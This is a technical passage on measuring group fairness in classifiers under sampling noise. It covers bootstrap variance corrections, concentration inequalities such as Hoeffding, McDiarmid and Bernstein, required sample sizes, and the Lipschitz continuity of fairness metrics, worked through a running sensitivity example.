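The zeros in the first scenario make sense. The sampling variance is 0.16/50 = 0.0032, so the uncorrected bootstrap results centre on about 0.0064 and the results corrected once on about 0.0032. With 100 groups, the results scatter too little around those values for the intervals to include the true variance of zero. When performance really differs between groups, the true variance is 0.055 and the noise is relatively small, so some of these intervals still contain it. The coverage of the double-corrected intervals exceeds 95% for the fair models partly because those intervals can miss zero only by lying entirely above it.

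Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2022), in *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction*, summarised gaps in error rates by their average, maximum and variance. In their simulations, all their estimation methods overstated unfairness in small samples when the true unfairness was low. The ordinary bootstrap also fails for a nearly fair model, because absolute gaps cannot fall below zero and the true value lies at or near that boundary. They used a rescaled bootstrap instead, which draws samples smaller than the original dataset and adjusts for the difference. For a COVID-19 risk model with 3,519 patients, they drew samples of about 1,000. They could not calculate an interval for the rate of missed cases among younger Black patients, because that group was too small to vary between samples.

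### A changed conclusion on real data

Lum and colleagues then applied the double correction to Adult, a census dataset with 48,842 people. They trained a model to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year and tested it on 30% of the records, with 87.3% accuracy. They compared five racial groups, eight age groups and all 40 combinations. The groups varied widely in size. White people made up 86% of the test set, the American Indian or Eskimo group made up 0.9%, and the oldest age group made up 0.1%, or about 15 people.

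For sensitivity, the uncorrected intervals were clearly above zero for both race and age, which would normally be strong evidence of a disparity. The double-corrected intervals included zero, so they are not enough to confidently call the model unfair, though they do not show that it is fair.

### Where the correction stops working

The double correction estimates the variance between groups, which can be small even when one group among many is badly served. If the true sensitivity is 80% in 19 groups and 50% in the twentieth, the standard deviation between groups is under 7 percentage points, while the largest gap is 30. The variance also does not show which group is badly served.

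The correction requires a usable variance estimate for every group, and the smallest groups have too few people to produce one. For a group of one, the estimated sampling variance is always zero, so the correction subtracts nothing for the noisiest rates. Lum and colleagues found that many combinations of race and ten-year age band in the Adult dataset contain only one person.

A corrected variance of zero can also give false reassurance when there are only a few groups, as in an audit of five racial groups. *Utilizing subgroup information in random-effects meta-analysis of few studies* (2025) describes this problem in meta-analysis, the field the estimator comes from. When classical methods estimate the variation between studies as zero, analysts assume that all the studies share one true effect, which usually makes their intervals overoptimistic.

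### Alternatives to the variance

Himmelreich and colleagues, who include Lum, propose replacing equality with a minimum standard. Their cautious version calculates p̂ − 1.64 standard errors for each group and reports the lowest result. Their lenient version reports the lowest value of p̂ + 1.64 standard errors. In the first example, where the model detected 5 of B's 6 sick patients and 43 of A's 54, the cautious figure is 58% and the lenient one is 89%, a wide range that shows the uncertainty. Tiny groups are still a problem, because B's lower limit would be 100% if the model had detected all six patients. Himmelreich and colleagues also acknowledge that the lenient version can reward an analyst for collecting too little data.

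*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) still measures gaps but counts only the part of each gap that is hard to attribute to noise. Its "significant excess" is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the gap's confidence interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. If a gap of 20 points has an interval from 5 to 35, the excess is 5 points; if the interval runs from −5 to 45, the excess is zero. The final score is the average excess over all groups. Because the score uses 95% intervals without adjusting for the number of groups, about 2 in 40 groups with no real gap would still show an excess. A real gap in a small group can also go uncounted.

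The same work shows that trying to remove gaps that may be noise can worsen a model's predictions. On the German Credit data, almost no sensitivity gap was statistically significant. A training method that penalised gaps regardless of significance raised the model's log-loss, a measure of prediction error, from about 0.53 to 0.69, the same score as a model that gives everyone a 50% probability. The version with a significance threshold stayed near 0.53 under the same penalty weight.

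Another approach is to reduce the noise in each group's rate before comparing groups. Herlihy and Dudík (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, use regression to share information between groups. They report considerably more accurate estimates than separate group averages, especially for small groups. Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, adjust a small group's counts with data from other groups. Borrowing information reduces noise, but it can shrink a real difference if the small group is unlike the others.

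Research on the "winner's curse" is more relevant than the variance to an audit of the worst-served group. Zrnic and Fithian (*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, 2024) developed a "zoom correction" that gives valid inference for whichever candidate looks best among many, and the same logic applies to the one that looks worst. *Valuing Winners* (2026) found that the bias is largest in small samples with nearly equal candidates, and that some resampling methods overcorrect in those conditions. In a fairness audit, overcorrection would make the worst-served group look better off than it is.

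## Bounding the fluctuation with concentration inequalities

The standard errors calculated so far depend on the true rates, which an analyst has to guess or estimate. A concentration inequality gives an upper limit on the probability that an estimate lies further than a given distance from its expected value. Most of those below are "distribution-free", meaning they hold whatever the true rates are, so an analyst can use them without knowing those rates.

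This generality makes the bounds wide. A limit that holds for every true rate must hold for the least favourable one, so it is wider than necessary for all the others. The bounds also assume that the test patients are independent draws from the population of interest, and that the developers chose the model and its threshold without looking at the test set.

In *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data* (2021), Segal, Adi and colleagues built a certification scheme around the second assumption. A regulator runs a company's model on test data the company has never seen, while cryptography hides the model from the regulator. The model counts as "ε-fair" if its largest gap is below ε with confidence 1 − δ, and the guarantee requires a minimum number of test cases in every group. A company that knew the test data could tune an unfair model to pass, so in that case the regulator randomly alters the test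 cases. If developers choose a model after repeatedly checking the same data, the bounds need an extra term for how much the model depends on those data. Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund derive such a term for demographic parity in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026).

### Hoeffding's inequality for one group rate

Let p be a group's true rate and p̂ the estimate from n independent patients. Wassily Hoeffding's inequality of 1963 then gives

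Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

where Pr is a probability and exp(x) is e to the power x. For a 95% statement, set the right-hand side to δ = 0.05 and solve for the half-width t:

t = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

The natural logarithm of 40 is 3.69. The half-width is √(3.69/12) = 0.55 for B's 6 sick patients and 0.18 for A's 54. If the model detects 5 of the 6 patients in B, the interval runs from 28% to 100%, since sensitivity cannot exceed 100%.

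The bound is very conservative here. If the true sensitivity is 80%, an estimate can miss it by 55 points only if the model detects at most one of the six patients. That happens in 0.16% of test sets, well below the 5% that the bound allows. In 98% of test sets, the estimate is within 30 points of the truth.

Because n is under a square root, halving the half-width requires quadrupling n. A half-width of 0.05 for B's sensitivity requires 738 sick patients in B. Only 2% of all test patients are sick members of B, so the test set would need about 36,900 patients, 123 times as many as it has.

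The proof starts from Markov's inequality, under which a nonnegative quantity with average m reaches a level c with probability at most m/c. Hoeffding applied this to exp(λ × total error), where λ is a positive number. The exponential turns the sum of the patients' errors into a product, and because the patients are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages. For a score between 0 and 1 with average p, each factor is the average of exp(λ(score − p)), which is at most exp(λ²/8) by Hoeffding's lemma. The probability of an error of at least t in one direction is therefore at most exp(nλ²/8 − λnt). This is smallest at λ = 4t, where it equals exp(−2nt²). Doubling this bound covers both directions.

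The lemma also makes the bound conservative. A normally distributed error with variance 1/4 would give exactly exp(λ²/8), and 1/4 is the largest variance a score between 0 and 1 can have. Hoeffding's inequality therefore in effect uses the variance of a 50% rate, whatever the true rate is.

### The union bound for several groups

An audit of eight groups produces eight intervals. If each one fails with probability 5%, the chance that at least one fails can be much higher. The union bound limits it: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. This holds even when the events depend on each other. To keep the overall failure probability at δ, an analyst can allow each of K groups a share of δ/K, which changes the half-width to

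t = √(ln(2K/δ) / (2n))

The 95% half-width is 0.27 for one group of 25 patients and 0.34 for eight such groups at once. It grows slowly because the number of groups appears only inside a logarithm. For the 2,592 intersectional groups that Himmelreich and colleagues counted, the half-width would be 0.48 with 25 patients in each, but the 64,800 patients required would be hard to find.

The union bound also works for a gap, but it gives a loose result. Allowing each of the two sensitivities a 2.5% probability of failure gives half-widths of 0.60 for B and 0.20 for A. If both bounds hold, the estimated gap is within 0.81 of the true gap. This sum allows for the worst errors in A and B occurring together in opposite directions, which is very unlikely when the groups are independent.

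### McDiarmid's inequality for a gap

Colin McDiarmid's inequality deals with the gap as a whole. It applies to any function f of independent inputs that no single input can change by much. Suppose that replacing input i changes f by at most cᵢ, its bounded difference. Then

Pr(|f − E f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2t² / Σcᵢ²)

where E f is the average of f over repeated test sets.

For a gap, hold the group sizes fixed for now, so that another patient from B always replaces a patient from B. One replacement changes B's rate, and therefore the gap, by at most 1/n_B. There are n_B such patients, each contributing 1/n_B² to the sum, so together they contribute 1/n_B. Group A contributes 1/n_A in the same way, and the bound becomes

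Pr(|gap − expected gap| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2t² / (1/n_A + 1/n_B))

With 54 sick patients in one group and 6 in B, the 95% half-width is 0.58. This is much smaller than the 0.81 from the union bound. It is only slightly larger than the 0.55 for B alone, because B's term has a small denominator and makes up most of the sum. If the same 60 sick patients were split equally between the groups, the half-width would be 0.35.

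The proof extends Hoeffding's by revealing the patients' records one at a time and recalculating the metric's expected final value after each one. Given the records already revealed, record i can move that expectation only within a range of width cᵢ, so Hoeffding's lemma applies to each step. Multiplying the resulting bounds gives Σcᵢ² in place of Hoeffding's n equal terms.

For the signed gap, which is a weighted sum of independent scores, Hoeffding's inequality gives the same result. McDiarmid's inequality is more useful for metrics that aren't sums. It applies to the absolute gap with the same half-width, since taking the absolute value never makes a change larger. It also applies to the largest gap among several groups, for which Σcᵢ² is the sum of 1/n over all the groups.

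### Distance from the expected estimate

McDiarmid's inequality bounds how far an estimate is likely to fall from its expected value, which can differ from the true value. The expected value equals the true value for the signed gap, but upward bias makes it larger than the true value for the absolute gap.

With more groups, the difference between the average measured gap and the true gap can be larger than the fluctuation. In the earlier example of eight groups of 25 patients with equal true rates, the largest gap averages 22.5 points with a standard deviation of only about 7, so most test sets show a largest gap between 16 and 28 points. An analyst who repeated the audit would get similar answers each time and might take that as confirmation of a real gap, although the true gap is zero.

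A bound on the distance to the truth needs one more step. For two groups it costs nothing. Let D be the estimated signed gap and d the true one. Then

| |D| − |d| | ≤ |D − d|

so whenever the signed gap is within 0.58 of its true value, the absolute gap is too. With more groups, the error in the largest gap cannot exceed the worst error in any of the pairwise signed gaps. Eight groups form 28 pairs, and a union bound over the pairs gives a half-width of 0.53 around the true largest gap. Applying McDiarmid's inequality directly to the largest gap gives 0.77 around the expected estimate, so in this case the bound on the distance to the truth is also the tighter one. Neither is of much practical use, since a fair model and one with a 50-point gap would both be compatible with an estimate of 22.5 points.

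### The Efron-Stein inequality for the variance

A 95% bound describes unusually bad test sets. For the typical fluctuation, the variance is more informative, and the Efron-Stein inequality limits it for any function of independent inputs that has a finite variance. Let fᵢ′ be the value of the metric after an independent new draw has replaced input i. Then

Var(f) ≤ ½ Σ E[(f − fᵢ′)²]

The proof again reveals the records one at a time. The successive changes in the metric's expected final value are uncorrelated, so the metric's variance is the sum of their variances. The variance of the i-th change is at most the average variance of the metric when only record i varies and the others stay fixed. The factor of ½ is there because the squared difference between two independent draws averages twice their variance.

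For the signed gap, the inequality is exact. The scores of an old and a new patient from B have an average squared difference of 2p(1 − p), which leads back to the familiar p(1 − p)/n_B. An analyst who does not know p can use the bounded differences instead. A quantity that stays within a range of width c has a variance of at most c²/4, so

variance of a gap ≤ ¼ (1/n_A + 1/n_B)

In the sensitivity example, this bounds the standard deviation at 0.215, while the true value is 0.172. The difference comes entirely from using 0.25 instead of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The same formula holds for the absolute gap. Adding 1/n for each further group extends it to the largest gap, but the bound is looser in that case. For the eight groups of 25, it gives 0.28, about four times the actual standard deviation.

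A bound on the variance only loosely limits the probability of extreme errors. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of an error of at least t is at most the variance divided by t², so a standard deviation bound of 0.215 gives a 95% half-width of 0.96 for the gap. McDiarmid's inequality gives 0.58 from the same bounded differences.

### Bernstein's inequality for rare events

Hoeffding's inequality is particularly wasteful for rare events, because a rate near zero has a variance far below 1/4. Sergei Bernstein's inequality takes the variance into account:

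Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−nt² / (2p(1 − p) + 2t/3))

Hoeffding's bound has the same form with ½ as the denominator inside the exponential, so Bernstein's is tighter whenever 2p(1 − p) + 2t/3 is less than ½. Bernstein's proof replaces Hoeffding's lemma with an estimate based on the variance. This estimate relies on the fact that if a score's error never exceeds 1, the averages of the cubed error and all higher powers are no larger than the variance. The term 2t/3 allows for those higher powers and matters most in small samples, where t is large.

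The table compares the two bounds for the sensitivities in the running example and for a stricter threshold at which only 2% of healthy patients trigger a false alarm.

| Group rate | True rate | Denominator | Hoeffding half-width, in points | Bernstein half-width, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, group B | 80% | 6 | 55 | 69 |
| Sensitivity, group A | 80% | 54 | 18 | 17 |
| False positive rate, group B | 2% | 24 | 28 | 14 |
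| False positive rate, group A | 2% | 216 | 9 | 3 |

Bernstein's bound is a third to a half as wide as Hoeffding's for the false positive rates, but wider for B's sensitivity. Its formula contains the true rate, so it is not distribution-free. An analyst who is confident that the false positive rate is below 5% can insert the variance for 5%. Other versions use the estimated variance and add an allowance for the error in that estimate, but with 24 patients the allowance can cancel the benefit.

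### When group sizes vary between test sets

The gap bounds so far assume fixed denominators. As with the standard error, this assumption suits a finished test set or a study that recruits a set number of sick patients from each group.

Before the data are collected, or when a theorem treats the whole test set as n random draws, the group sizes vary too. Replacing one patient may then substitute a member of B for a member of A, which changes both denominators. B might contain only one sick patient, and replacing that patient could change B's sensitivity from 0% to 100%. So a bounded difference that holds for every possible test set must be at least 1. With 300 patients and cᵢ = 1, the right-hand side of McDiarmid's inequality stays above 1 for every possible gap, so the inequality gives no information.

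Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, a study of why models that look fair on their training data can look less fair on new data. They let the bounded difference depend on the group sizes. Their demographic parity metric divides the number of positive predictions in each group by the group's size plus 2, which avoids division by zero. They show that replacing one patient changes the absolute gap by at most

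β = 1/(n_A + 2) + 1/(n_B + 2)

If the old and new patients belong to the same group, only one of the two terms is needed. If they belong to different groups, both rates change. The group sizes are random, so β is random as well, and the Efron-Stein inequality gives

variance of the gap ≤ (n/4) × average of β²

where n is the size of the whole test set. For 30 patients in B and 270 in A, the standard deviation is at most about 0.30, or 0.31 after averaging over the possible group sizes. The fixed-size formula gives 0.10.

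Very little of this difference reflects real fluctuation. If the true rate of positive predictions is 26% in both groups, random group sizes raise the standard deviation of the ordinary signed gap only from 8.4 to about 8.6 points. The bound triples because it applies the full β of about 0.035, which is mostly the effect of a change in B, to all 300 patients. The fixed-size calculation uses a bounded difference of only 1/270 for each of the 270 patients in A.

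For equalized odds, Laakom and colleagues add the sensitivity gap to the gap in false positive rates, and limit the effect of one replacement to 2/(m + 2), where m is the smallest denominator. In the example, m is 6 on average, and the resulting limit on the standard deviation is at least 2.2. This limit is uninformative because the metric ranges from 0 to 2, so its standard deviation cannot exceed 1.

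Adding 2 to the denominators also introduces a bias. With a true sensitivity of 80% in both groups, B's adjusted sensitivity averages 0.8 × 6/8 = 60% and A's 0.8 × 54/56 = 77%, so a model with no true gap would appear to have one of 17 points. Laakom and colleagues define the population value of the metric as the average of the estimate over repeated samples, so this bias is not an error under their definition. Their bounds, like McDiarmid's inequality, apply to the estimate's distance from that average.

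Their variance bound is sound, but the next step is doubtful. To obtain exponential bounds for trained models, they put the variance bound into Hoeffding's lemma, which requires a limit on a quantity's range. A limit on its variance is not enough, because a quantity with a small variance can still, on rare occasions, take extreme values. Here, that happens when the test set includes hardly anyone from the smaller group.

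### How many patients the guarantees require

Older work handles random group sizes by first bounding the number of patients in each group and then bounding the rates given those numbers. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) used this method for equalized odds in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*. They point out that no finite sample can verify exact equality, so they test instead whether the larger of the two gaps, in sensitivity or in false positive rate, is below a chosen limit.

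Let P be the share of the population in the rarest combination of group and true condition. In the running example, that is the sick patients in B, with P = 0.02. Woodworth and colleagues first use a Chernoff bound, a relative of Hoeffding's inequality that suits counts of rare events. The probability that a test set contains fewer than half the expected nP patients of this kind is at most exp(−nP/8). If at least half are present, Hoeffding's inequality limits the error in each rate, and a union bound combines the two groups and the two conditions. The result is that if

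n > 8 ln(8/δ) / P

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated gap is within 2√(ln(16/δ)/(nP)) of the true gap. The guarantee concerns the true gap and not merely the expected estimate.

At 95% confidence, the condition for the guarantee is met at about 2,030 patients, but the half-width is then still 0.75. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about 461,000 patients. The fixed-size bound reaches 0.05 for the sensitivity gap alone with about 820 sick patients in B, or 41,000 patients in total. The older bound needs many more patients because it covers both gaps at once, assumes that only half the expected patients appear in the sample, and adds the two groups' worst errors together. Woodworth and colleagues also propose a test that distinguishes a perfectly fair model from one with a gap of at least a given size. For a gap of 10 points, their formula requires about 517,000 patients.

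*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018), the work behind the Fairlearn package, gives a similar guarantee for models that its training method produces. The error in each fairness constraint shrinks as the group's own denominator, n, grows, typically at a rate of 1/√n.

The confidence level in Agarwal and colleagues' theorem is 1 − (|J| + 1)δ by a union bound, where |J| is the number of rates involved. Equalized odds with two groups involves six rates, for A, for B and for everyone, each among the sick and among the healthy. One more δ covers the model's overall error, so 95% confidence requires δ = 0.05/7. The theorem also has a term for the complexity of the family of models, because training selects a model on the same data. A fixed model with a fresh test set does not need that term. Their framework also rules out predictive parity, because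 it requires denominators that do not depend on the model. That restriction does not apply to a fixed model, so once the number of flagged patients is known, Hoeffding's inequality applies to the positive predictive value like any other group rate.

Some published conditions are far stricter than the problem requires. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness Through Regularization for Learning to Rank*, adapted the two-stage proof to systems that select search results. Their lemma for equal opportunity requires

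N > 8 ln(8/δ) / P²

For a group that makes up 2% of the data (P = 0.02), N must exceed 101,000 at 95% confidence. N is the number of search queries, which correspond to patients if each query has a single item. The condition divides by P², whereas Woodworth and colleagues divide by P, which is a factor of 50 for this group.

The extra factor comes from the inequality that Konstantinov and Lampert use to bound the number of items in the rarest group. Because items from the same query may depend on each other, the proof needs a form of Hoeffding's inequality that allows for dependence. This form divides the number of records by the size of the largest cluster, so 100 scans from 20 patients with five scans each would count as 20. Like the original inequality, it does not account for how little the count of a rare group varies in absolute terms. The table shows what different arguments require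 to ensure that at least half the expected number of patients are present, with a failure probability of δ/8, or 0.6%.

| Argument | Condition | Patients needed when P = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Konstantinov and Lampert, lemma as stated | 8 ln(8/δ) / P² | 101,500 |
| Konstantinov and Lampert, as used in the proof | 2 ln(8/δ) / P² | 25,400 |
| Bernstein's inequality | about 9.2 ln(8/δ) / P | 2,300 |
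| Woodworth and colleagues, Chernoff bound | 8 ln(8/δ) / P | 2,030 |
| Exact binomial calculation | none | about 1,000 |

A requirement of 100,000 patients therefore comes from one particular proof. If patients are independent, the same guarantee about the count holds with 1,000. When a test set does not meet such a condition, the theorem does not apply to it, but another bound may.

*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studies how much data an auditor needs to audit demographic parity when the company may change its model after the audit. The auditor receives cases labelled by the current model, together with the class of models to which the company may switch. "Weak" auditing requires finding one model in that class that has the same demographic parity gap as the current one, up to a small error, while "strong" auditing requires finding all such models.

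Ajarra and Basu prove that both tasks are possible for any finite class of models. For weak auditing of infinite classes, they introduce the "SP dimension" (SP stands for statistical parity), which measures how complex the permitted updates are. Their sample sizes depend on this dimension. Auditing a single fixed model doesn't require it, because the group denominators are enough to bound the error in the model's gap.

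## What Lipschitz continuity adds, and when it fails

The bounds so far apply to group rates and to the gaps between them. An audit may report something else computed from the same rates, such as a ratio. Lipschitz continuity, named after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, lets an analyst carry a bound on the rates over to such a metric without a new probability argument. A function f is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number L such that, for all inputs x and y,

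|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × (distance between x and y)

The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant. For f(x) = 3x it is 3, because the output always changes three times as much as the input. The square root function has no Lipschitz constant on the interval [0, 1], because its slope grows without bound as x approaches 0.

Let the input be the group rates and the output be the fairness metric. If every estimated rate is within t of its true value, the estimated metric is within L × t of the true metric. This bounds the estimated metric's distance from the true metric, whereas McDiarmid's inequality bounds its distance from its own expected value.

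For eight groups of 25 patients, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound put all eight rates within 0.34 of their true values with 95% confidence. The largest gap has L = 2, so it is within 0.68 of its true value. This is looser than the 0.53 from the bound over pairs of groups, but the same eight intervals bound the error of every Lipschitz metric at once. For example, the largest distance between any group's rate and the unweighted average of the eight rates has L = 1.75, so it is within 0.59 of its true value. An analyst could choose between these two metrics after seeing the data and still have 95% confidence.

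### The constant depends on how distance is measured

Several rates can change in different directions at once, and there is more than one way to measure the overall change. If A's rate rises by 3 percentage points and B's falls by 3, the gap between them changes by 6.

| Distance between the old and new rates | Value here, in points | Lipschitz constant of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the changes | 6 | 1 |
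| Euclidean norm (square root of the sum of the squared changes) | 4.2 | √2 |
| Maximum norm (largest single change) | 3 | 2 |

If only one rate changes, the gap changes by the same amount and all three distances are equal, so the ratio is 1. An analyst who uses this ratio as the constant for the maximum norm will underestimate the error, because two rates that are each accurate to within 10 percentage points can produce a gap that is wrong by 20.

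The constants in the table also hold for the absolute gap and for the largest gap among any number of groups. The largest gap is the maximum of the signed gaps between all pairs of groups, and the maximum of several functions has a Lipschitz constant no larger than the largest of theirs. Adding groups therefore leaves L unchanged, although it makes the largest gap noisier.

### A bound on the variance

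With the Euclidean norm, L also limits the variance of a metric. Let M = f(p̂) be the estimated metric and f(p) its true value. The average squared distance between M and any fixed number, including f(p), is at least the variance of M. So

Var(M) ≤ E[(f(p̂) − f(p))²] ≤ L² × E[Σ(p̂ₖ − pₖ)²] = L² × Σ Var(p̂ₖ)

where k runs over the groups. The second step is the Lipschitz condition, squared. The last step holds because, with fixed denominators, each estimated rate equals the true rate on average.

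For a signed gap between two groups, the Lipschitz constant L is √2, so the bound is 2 × (variance of A's rate + variance of B's rate). This is twice the true variance when the groups are independent. In the running example, the bound limits the standard error of the sensitivity gap to 24 points, but it is actually 17. The constant has to be √2 to cover the case where errors in A and B are always equal in size and opposite in direction. When the groups are independent, errors in the same direction partly cancel in the gap, which on average offsets the effect of errors in opposite directions.

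The middle term of the inequality is the mean squared error, which equals the variance plus the square of the bias, so the bound also limits the upward bias. For the eight groups of 25 with a true rate of 20%, the bound is 2 × 8 × 0.0064 = 0.102, so the typical distance between the estimated and the true largest gap is at most 32 points. The actual distance is about 24 points, most of which is bias.

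If the groups have no patients in common, the Efron-Stein inequality gives a tighter limit on the variance alone. It replaces one group's rate at a time, so the constant of 1 for a single moving rate is legitimate, and the result is

Var(M) ≤ Σ Var(p̂ₖ)

This is exact for the signed gap, but it does not apply when groups overlap, as when an audit compares Black patients with the whole test set. The bound with L² still applies in that case because its derivation does not assume independence between groups.

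### Ratios of small rates

The demographic parity ratio is Lipschitz continuous only if every positive prediction rate stays above some positive number δ. Let m be the lowest rate and h the highest, and let m′ and h′ be their values after every rate has moved by at most t. Neither the lowest nor the highest rate can have moved by more than t, so

|m/h − m′/h′| = |m(h′ − h) + h(m − m′)| / (hh′) ≤ t(m + h) / (hh′) ≤ 2t/h′ ≤ 2t/δ

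The third step uses m ≤ h. The constant in the maximum norm is thus 2/δ, and no smaller one works for all rates above δ. (Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Fair Federated Learning under Demographic Disparities and Data Imbalance*, state 1/δ² instead.)

With δ = 0.05 the constant is 40, so an error of one percentage point in each rate can move the ratio by up to 0.40. If two groups both have a true rate of 6% and the estimates are 5% and 7%, the estimated ratio is 0.71 instead of 1, which is below the four-fifths threshold. The same errors around a rate of 60% would give a ratio of 0.97.

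The constant is much larger if the analyst fixes in advance which group's rate is the numerator, as Besse and colleagues do. The ratio can then exceed 1, so the step that used m ≤ h no longer holds, and the constant becomes 1/δ + 1/δ², which is 420 for δ = 0.05.

The ratio of two rates has no finite Lipschitz constant when the rates can reach zero. Two rates of 0.1% have a ratio of 1, but if one of them drops to zero the ratio drops to 0, and if both do it is undefined. Observed rates of zero are common in small groups. If a model flags 5% of patients in both groups, a group of 30 has no flagged patients in about 21% of test sets, and the ratio is then 0 or undefined even though the model is fair by this metric.

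The floor must also hold for the estimated rates, which can fall below it in a small group even when the true rate is above it. If the true rate is 10%, twice the floor of 5%, a group of 30 has at most one flagged patient in 18% of test sets. Its estimated rate is then at most 3.3%, and the constant of 40 no longer applies.

### A denominator that the model sets

Positive predictive value is also a ratio, the share of the group's patients who are both flagged and sick divided by the share who are flagged. The numerator can't exceed the denominator, so the derivation above also gives a constant of 2/δ, where δ is now a lower bound on the group's positive prediction rate.

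A study team can enlarge the denominator of sensitivity by recruiting more sick patients. It cannot fix the number of flagged patients in the same way, because that number depends on the model and its threshold. The model in the running example flagged 8 of B's 30 patients. A stricter model might flag 2 of the same 30, so comparing the two on one test set would mean comparing estimates with very different amounts of noise.

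Replacing a patient can change both the numerator and the denominator. If the model flagged only one patient in the group and an unflagged patient replaces that patient, the denominator becomes zero and the value is undefined.

Once the flagged patients have been counted, the gap between two positive predictive values has the same constants as any other gap.

### Scores near the threshold

Small changes in patients' scores cause only small changes in the gap between the groups' average scores. If no score moves by more than 0.01, neither average does, so the gap moves by at most 0.02. The gap between the shares of flagged patients has no such limit, because even a tiny change can move a score across the threshold and change the decision from 0 to 1.

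Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Retiring ΔDP*, give an eleven-person example of how much the gap in average scores can differ from the gap in flagging rates. One group has four people with a score of 0.4 and one with 0.9, and the other has six people with a score of 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, so the gap in average scores is zero. With a threshold of 0.5, however, the model flags one in five people in the first group and everyone in the second, a gap of 80 percentage points. With a threshold of 0.51, it flags nobody in the second group, and the gap becomes 20 points in the other direction.

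The two gaps are related, but only on average over thresholds. Han and colleagues prove that the gap in average scores is never larger than the gap in flagged shares averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. They also state that the two gaps must be equal at some threshold, which is true for continuously distributed scores but not for every finite test set. In another of their examples, one group has scores of 0.35 and 0.55 and the other has 0.45 and 0.65. The averages differ by 10 points, but the gap in flagged shares is 0 or 50 points at every threshold, so the two gaps are never equal.

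A theorem about average scores therefore does not limit the gap in decisions. *FairSplit* (2026), which proposes a method for training fairer classifiers, proves a bound on the largest distance between the groups' average raw scores, before the model assigns a class. Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker (2025), in *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness*, avoid confusing the two gaps by calling the gap in average probabilities "probabilistic demographic parity" and treating the thresholded version separately.

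Different metrics can also respond to the threshold in opposite ways. In the experiments in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026), raising the threshold brought the gap in false positive rates close to zero but pushed the gap in false negative rates toward its maximum of one. The gap in false negative rates is the same size as the gap in sensitivity.

A Lipschitz bound can still hold if few patients have scores close to the threshold. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) make this kind of assumption in *From Fragile to Certified*, where they look for the worst gap that could arise if the population's features shifted by a limited amount. They note that standard bounds do not apply because the usual fairness metrics are discontinuous. One of their conditions is that, for small d, the share of patients within a distance d of the decision boundary is at most proportional to d.

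Suppose that, on each side of the threshold, at most a fraction C × d of a group's patients have scores within d of it. If no score moves by more than d, the group's positive prediction rate changes by at most C × d, so C acts as the Lipschitz constant. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, C is 1, and a shift of 0.01 changes the rate by at most one percentage point. If they are spread evenly between 0.49 and 0.51, C is 50, and the same shift can change the rate by 50 points.

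The Lipschitz condition can hold for a population but cannot strictly hold for a test set. In a group of 30, one patient crossing the threshold changes the positive prediction rate by 3.3 percentage points, even if that patient's score moves by only a millionth. A guarantee that relies on the condition therefore needs a separate allowance for sampling noise.

### Replacing a patient

Much of the confusion about Lipschitz constants comes from papers that do not distinguish between a constant for changes in the group rates and one for changes in the patient records. For records, the distance between two test sets of the same size is the number of patients who differ, and the Lipschitz constant is the largest bounded difference. For the sensitivity gap in the running example, this constant is 1/6, which comes from replacing one patient in B.

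Mixing up the two inputs can make a bound far too narrow. B's bounded difference is 1/6, but someone who divides the gap's constant of 1 by the 300 patients in the test set would conclude that one patient can change the gap by at most 1/300. McDiarmid's inequality would then give a 95% half-width of 8 points instead of the correct 58. Writing 1/6 as L/300 requires L = 50, and L would have to be even larger if sick patients from B were rarer.

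The bounded difference that Laakom and colleagues derived for demographic parity depends explicitly on the group sizes. For a given total sample size, it is smallest when the groups are equal in size.

The input can also be a patient's features. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) describes a definition that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2012, under which a model is individually fair if its Lipschitz constant is at most 1, so similar people must receive similar outputs. This restricts how the model treats pairs of people but does not limit how much a group gap varies between test sets.

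### Changing the model

The best-known Lipschitz result for group fairness takes the model as its input. *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* (Mangold, Perrot and colleagues, 2023) examines how much differential privacy can affect fairness. Differential privacy adds random noise during training or to the finished model, so that nobody can confidently infer from the model whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The noise changes the model's parameters, which can in turn change the group rates.

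The proof uses the margin, which is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. A positive margin means a correct prediction. Mangold and colleagues assume that when the parameters move by a distance r, the margin of a given patient changes by at most ℓ × r, where ℓ may differ between patients. A prediction can switch between right and wrong only if the patient's margin was no further than ℓ × r from zero. Sensitivity in a group therefore changes by at most the share of its sick patients for whom |margin|/ℓ ≤ r. Markov's inequality turns this share into a simpler bound:

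change in sensitivity ≤ r × average of (ℓ / |margin|) over the group's sick patients

The average serves as the Lipschitz constant. The result is "pointwise" because the average depends on the starting model. For the difference between a group's sensitivity and the whole population's, the constant is the sum of two such averages, one for the group and one for the population.

A single patient near the decision boundary can dominate the average. Suppose ℓ = 1, five of B's six sick patients have margins of 0.25, and the sixth has a margin of 0.001. The average is 4 for the first five and 170 for all six. If a population's margins are spread evenly across zero, the average is infinite and the theorem gives no bound. The step before Markov's inequality still works in that case, because the share of patients with margins close to zero is small. Mangold and colleagues also give tighter bounds,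 which they use in their experiments. One ignores every patient whose margin is too large for the prediction to change.

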